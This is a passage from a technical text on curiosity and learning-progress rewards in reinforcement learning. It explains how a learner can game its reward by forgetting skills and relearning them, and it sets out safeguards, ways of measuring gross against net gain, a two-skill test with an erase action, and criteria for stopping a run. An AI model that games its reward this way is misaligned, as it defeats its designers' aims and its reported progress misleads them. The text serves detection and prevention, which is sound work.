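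| What happened | Frozen copy's error today | Robot's error today | Reward for reaching 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot forgot | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The gripper wore down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

PowerPlay also distinguishes a forgotten skill from a changed environment. The program feeds the recorded inputs of an old task to the current solver and checks whether the solver produces the same actions. If it does, it has kept the skill, even if those actions no longer achieve the goal. Schmidhuber therefore treats the same goal in a changed environment as a new task.

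Neither test shows who caused the change. If the robot wore down its own gripper by slamming it against the table, the frozen copy would fail too, and the robot could earn reward for adapting to the damage. The designer should reset the baseline only for changes the robot can't cause, such as a technician installing a new gripper. Testing the copy also takes time, and noisy results can look like a change in the world.

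A less demanding option is to let the record fade toward the learner's current error by at most a small amount d at each measurement. The total reward is then at most the starting error, minus the lowest possible error, plus d for each measurement. With d = 0.01, a learner that stays at 0.2 earns 0.01 every time. One that loses the skill and returns to 0.2 after 60 measurements earns 0.60 on its return, the same as it would have earned by staying. With discounting, or after a longer absence, it earns less than by staying. Unreachable or lucky records also fade in time. However, the learner keeps earning reward while it learns nothing new, so d has to be small compared with the reward for real progress.

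The table below includes three safeguards from earlier sections for comparison.

| Safeguard | Cycle it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | Loss and recovery within one continuous count | Losses after the horizon or between resets | Little reward for upkeep in a changing world |
| Fixed test | Alternating between skills when only the current one counts | Skills outside the test | Test data that the learner can't influence |
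| Absolute progress for choosing tasks only | Accidental fading under a teacher that ignores declines | Unnoticed declines and skills that undo each other | Practice time |
| Best-so-far reward | Repeated recovery to an old level | Permanent forgetting | No reward for needed recovery |
| Highest inventory so far | Dropping and re-collecting items in one episode | The same items in the next episode | A record for every item |
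| PowerPlay | Loss and relearning of recorded tasks | Skills not on record | Retesting |
| Stored modules | Overwriting one region's knowledge while training on another | Discarded modules and forgetting within a region | Storage and less shared learning |
| Rehearsal and weight protection | None completely, but losses are smaller | Reward for whatever the learner still forgets | Extra training or slower learning of new skills |
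| Fixed compressor | Forgetting a pattern to find it interesting again | Noise that the agent makes and repeats | No reward for learning itself |
| Baseline from a frozen copy | Passing off forgetting as a change in the world | Changes that the agent causes | Extra testing |
| Fading record | Earning more by relearning than by remembering | Reward for standing still | A weaker signal for new learning |

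## Testing a system for forgetting cycles

Even with safeguards in place, a designer needs to check whether the finished system goes through forgetting cycles. Total reward is a poor guide, because clipped progress adds to it whether the learner is learning something new or relearning something it had forgotten, so the designer has to measure competence separately.

### Comparing gross gain with net gain

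1. Before training, set aside a test for every task that matters, including tasks the learner may stop practising. Don't let the learner train on these tests or see its scores, or it may fit the tests instead of the tasks.
2. At regular intervals, save a copy of the learner, switch off the copy's learning and test it on every task.
3. Alongside the scores, record the reward since the last test, the tasks practised and any settings the learner can change.
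4. For each task, add up all the rises in competence to get the *gross gain*, then add up all the falls. The gross gain minus the falls is the *net gain*.
5. Subtract the net gain over all tasks from the total reward, using the same units for both.

Step 4 has to treat each task separately. The robot whose single network can hold biting or bashing, but not both, has an average competence of 0.5 after every round. A designer who logged only the average would see a flat line, even though in each round one skill rises by 0.6 and the other falls by 0.6.

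The ratio of gross to net gain is easy to interpret, but it becomes useless when the net gain is close to zero. The difference between gross and net gain, which equals the total of the falls, is more reliable.

Mittal and Gupta call the result of step 5 the reward excess. Under signed progress, it should be zero if the reward uses the same scores as the log. If it grows, some losses are not being counted, perhaps because the baseline was reset or individual rewards are capped.

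### How noise imitates a cycle

Suppose a learner's true success rate stays at 0.5 and each test has 200 attempts, the number Kanitscheider and colleagues use to illustrate noisy measurements of progress. The measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of 0.05. If negative differences count as zero, the average difference is about 0.02.

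After 100 comparisons, the gross gain is about 2.0, even though the learner never changed. A success rate can't rise by more than 1, so this is twice the largest possible real improvement.

Over 100 comparisons of successive tests, this false gain has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so roughly 95% of such runs would give a figure between 1.6 and 2.4. A gross gain of 2.2 is therefore no evidence of a cycle, but 3.5 would be hard to explain by test noise alone. A designer can check the formula by testing one frozen copy 101 times and calculating its gross gain in the same way. Making four times as many attempts per test would halve the false gain.

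### How often to test

Tests that are too far apart can miss a loss of skill. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and tested them after every update instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered. They call this dip the *stability gap* and suggest that researchers had not noticed it because they usually tested only between tasks.

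De Lange and colleagues trained one network on 100 kinds of image in 20 groups, while retraining it on stored examples from earlier groups. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%. They also recorded the network's lowest accuracy on each earlier group since it had learned that group. These lowest accuracies averaged 0.5% when they tested after every update, and 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 updates.

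They also measured the largest fall and the largest rise within a moving window of tests. Over windows of 100 updates, the largest fall averaged 64.6 percentage points and the largest rise 67.6. These measures suit a learner that chooses its own training, because nobody has to mark where one task ends and the next begins.

Frequent tests add more noise, but the designer can keep every result and compare them at several intervals afterwards. Suppose one learner stays at a success rate of 0.5, while another alternates between 0.8 and 0.2, spending 10,000 training steps at each level. The designer tests both every 1,000 steps for 100,000 steps, with 200 attempts per test. The table gives the expected gross gain when the designer compares successive tests, or only every fifth, tenth or twentieth test.

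| Steps between compared tests | Gross gain, steady learner | Gross gain, cycling learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The cycling learner actually recovers 0.6 five times, for a total of 3.0. As the interval between tests grows, its gross gain settles near that figure, while the steady learner's keeps shrinking. At an interval of 20,000 steps, the tests no longer detect the cycle because they all fall at the same point in it.

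A teacher that uses progress to choose the next task can't wait until the end of the run to pick the interval between the scores it compares. It therefore faces the trade-off in Kanitscheider and colleagues' formula, where a short interval makes the estimate of progress noisy and a long one makes it lag behind the current slope. Suppose the slope of a learning curve rises by 10 percentage points per 1,000 steps with every 1,000 steps of training, and each test has 200 attempts. Comparing scores 100 steps apart gives a typical noise error of 50 points per 1,000 steps. Comparing scores 3,000 steps apart reduces the noise error to less than 2 points but makes the estimate 15 points too low. At 1,000 steps, the two errors are 5 points each, which is the best balance for this curve.

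### Finding the cause of a dip

After finding a dip and recovery, the designer can look for the cause by returning to a copy saved before the dip and continuing training several times, changing one thing each time. Each version needs several random seeds, since a dip in one run may be an accident of training.

| Possible cause | Intervention | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Retest the saved copies with many more attempts, and repeat the training with new seeds | The dip shrinks on retesting, or appears at no consistent point across seeds |
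| Interference between tasks | Fix the task order in advance, then try an order that mixes the tasks | The dip follows the practice of particular tasks and shrinks when they are mixed |
| A changed environment | Test a copy from before the dip under the new conditions, and repeat the run with conditions held constant | The old copy does badly too, and the dip disappears under constant conditions |
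| Reward for recovery | Switch from clipped to signed reward, and separately take away the learner's control over its data | The learner stops choosing what causes the loss, and the cycles stop |

A skill can disappear through interference from other tasks, and the learner may have chosen those tasks for the progress reward. To test whether the task order is enough to cause the loss, the designer can replay the exact order from the original run with the progress reward switched off. If the dip returns, the order is enough, though the learner may still have chosen it for the reward in the original run.

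Mixing the tasks may not remove every dip. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* reports that the stability gap grows as successive tasks become less alike, which is consistent with interference. But *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that the gap occurs even when the network retrains on all the old data together with the new. None of these classifiers received a reward for recovery, so we can infer very little about the reward from a brief dip after a change of task.

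Switching to signed reward also complicates the test, because it removes the net reward from a cycle but penalizes losses that happen for other reasons. Suppose a learner neglects an old skill because a new task gives it more reward. The penalty might lead it to keep practising the old skill, and the cycles would stop even though it had never been forgetting in order to earn reward for relearning. A best-so-far reward is a useful second comparison because it removes the reward for recovery without penalizing the loss. If the cycles stop under both rewards, the reward for recovery is the more likely cause, but if they stop only under signed reward, the cause may be the penalty.

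The designer should allow time for old habits to fade after changing the reward, or train new learners from the start under each rule. The designer should also check whether the progress measure directly selects the tasks. In the Minecraft curriculum it did, so changing from clipped to absolute progress changed what the agent practised. The cycles could have disappeared for that reason, so their disappearance didn't show that anything had been seeking reward for recovery.

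If a test takes away the learner's control over its data, the schedule that replaces the learner's choices must be comparable to them. If the learner used to practise two tasks in long blocks and the designer substitutes a random mixture, the interference between the tasks changes as well as the control. Giving the learner the task order from another run removes its control but keeps the long blocks.

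### A test with two skills

A small simulation can show whether a reward rule and a learning algorithm together produce deliberate cycles. Give an agent two skills, A and B, with a starting competence of 0.2 in each. It has four actions:

- Practise A, which raises competence at A to 0.8 in one step.
- Practise B, which raises competence at B by 0.1, up to 0.8.
- Erase A, which returns competence at A to 0.2.
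- Wait, which changes nothing.

The program measures both skills exactly after every action. The agent observes its current competence at each skill and, under the best-so-far rule, its best past competence too. It needs this information to predict which actions will earn reward. Competence is never reset during a run.

The table shows which behaviour earns the most reward with a discount factor of 0.9, and the undiscounted totals after 99 actions. Gains are for both skills together.

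| Reward | Best behaviour | Gross gain | Net gain | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Learn A, learn B, keep both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Clipped | Learn A, then erase and relearn it forever | 30.0 | 0.6 | 30.0 |
| Absolute | Learn A, then erase and relearn it forever | 30.0 | 0.6 | 59.4 |
| Best-so-far | Learn A, learn B, then no preference | At least 1.2 | 1.2 or 0.6 | 1.2 |

Under both the clipped and the absolute reward, the agent never learns B. Each step spent practicing B earns 0.1 but delays the next relearning of A, and that delay reduces the discounted reward by more than 0.1.

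The best-so-far agent can produce misleading results. Once it has learned both skills, no action earns a reward, including erasing A. If it then chooses among the four actions at random, it will lack skill A about half the time and relearn it about 11 times before the 99th action. These recoveries look like forgetting cycles in the log but earn no reward. The experiment therefore needs a control agent whose reward is always zero, and the designer should look for more erasures than that agent produces. The final count should also exclude random exploratory actions, which would sometimes erase A under any rule.

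Changing the discount factor gives a sharper test. Under clipped reward, an agent with a discount factor above 0.2 should start cycling before it learns B. Between 0 and 0.2, it should learn B first and cycle afterwards. At zero, it should learn B and then have no preference. Under absolute reward, it should cycle even at zero, because erasing A is rewarded immediately. If the agent's behaviour changes at about these points, that is strong evidence that it erases A for the reward.

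The erase button makes forgetting much easier than it is likely to be for a real learner. The designer can make it harder by requiring several presses in a row before A disappears. With a discount factor of 0.9 and clipped reward, the agent should still start cycling before it learns B if erasing takes three presses. If erasing takes four, the agent should learn B first and start cycling only when it can make no more progress on B. A short run could then show no cycling at all, so the designer needs to keep the simulation going well after the agent has mastered both skills.

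The last version replaces the button with a real neural network, in which training on other material can overwrite A. If cycles appear with the button but not with the network, the reward still favours cycles, but the learner has not found a workable way to forget. A change to its memory or training tools could make forgetting workable.

### Comparisons on changing tasks

Linke and colleagues ran the most thorough test of intrinsic rewards on quantities that change over time. They tried more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings and ran each one 200 times. Because they generated the quantities themselves, they could measure the agent's error on all of them at every step, including those it was ignoring.

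In their simplest problem, an agent could sample one constant quantity, two noisy ones with a fixed average and one that drifted. A sensible agent would learn the first three and then concentrate on the drifting one. One reward they tested was the absolute value of the windowed progress measure used in Oudeyer and colleagues' robots. With learners that had a fixed learning rate, only one of 12 window settings led to sensible behaviour, and it averaged errors over about 1,000 samples. None of the settings worked with learners that adjusted their own rate. A designer who tried one window and found poor behaviour could easily mistake a bad window for a bad reward, or the reverse.

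When the learners adjusted their own learning rates, the weight-change reward gave the lowest average error, 0.108, compared with 0.124 for the window-based reward. A harder problem had eight quantities, one of which occasionally jumped to a new value and stayed there. The weight-change reward again gave the lowest error. Bayesian surprise led the agent to sample the jumping quantity almost all the time and did worse than sampling every quantity equally.

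Linke and colleagues also found that judging a system only by what it chooses to sample can favour the one that learns worse. In one problem, the quantities swapped behaviour partway through. With very slow learners, the window-based reward led the agent to favour the drifting quantities, as intended, but the average error was 0.650. With faster learners, the agent sampled everything about equally, yet the average error was only 0.300.

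*Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) used weight change as the reward in a larger setting, where an agent learns many predictions that depend on its actions. It adopted this reward from the start, citing the earlier comparison and its own finding that the reward worked well, and focused on the difficulties of learning while the task changes.

*TeachMyAgent*, a benchmark by Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021), compares seven teachers, three of them based on learning progress, on simulated walking and climbing tasks. Separate tests isolate different difficulties, such as a task range that is mostly impossible or a student that overwrites old skills while learning new ones. The test with the forgetful student is a good way to find out whether a teacher detects fading skills. But the teachers select tasks by set procedures, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a teacher would learn to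 cause forgetting.

Mittal and Gupta's 2026 comparison of curricula used fixed puzzles instead of changing tasks. It also included ICM, a curiosity reward based on prediction error for features relevant to the agent's own actions. With ICM, 17.9% of training time went to noise, the lowest share for any reward in the comparison, but accuracy was only 34.7%, well below the result of dividing the time equally. RND, the curiosity reward that kept rising in James Bond, reached 37.1%. A program given information about which puzzles were learnable reached 39.1%, only slightly more than signed progress on a fixed test.

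None of these experiments gave a forgetful learner control over its own data and then compared signed, clipped and best-so-far reward. One could start with the two-skill test, which would take few resources.

### When to stop a training run

A designer should pause the run if total reward keeps growing after competence on the fixed tests has stopped improving, and the gap is too large to be test noise. The learner is then getting reward for something other than learning, whether or not it does so on purpose, and more training will reinforce whatever behavior produces the reward.

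Another reason to pause is that the learner increasingly chooses actions that destroy a skill it still has. Relearning after an accidental loss is much less worrying. In the two-skill test, the relevant measure is how often the agent erases A when its competence at A is 0.8. In a real system, it might be how often the learner switches to material known to overwrite a skill, reduces its own rehearsal or deletes stored examples.

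If the system is already in use, the designer should also stop when a skill needed for safe operation drops below its required level. The designer can look for the cause once the system is out of service. De Lange and colleagues make a similar point about safety-critical systems, where even a brief drop in accuracy can do harm and a later average would hide it.

Noise alone can make the gross gain larger than the net gain, so this difference is not enough reason to stop a run. A single dip after a change of task is not enough either, if the skill comes back and no essential function depended on it in the meantime. Networks often keep much of a skill that has disappeared from their scores, so a fast recovery is not suspicious in itself. A fall followed by a clear new record may be useful reorganisation, and the designer can let the run continue while checking that later falls also lead to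 new records.
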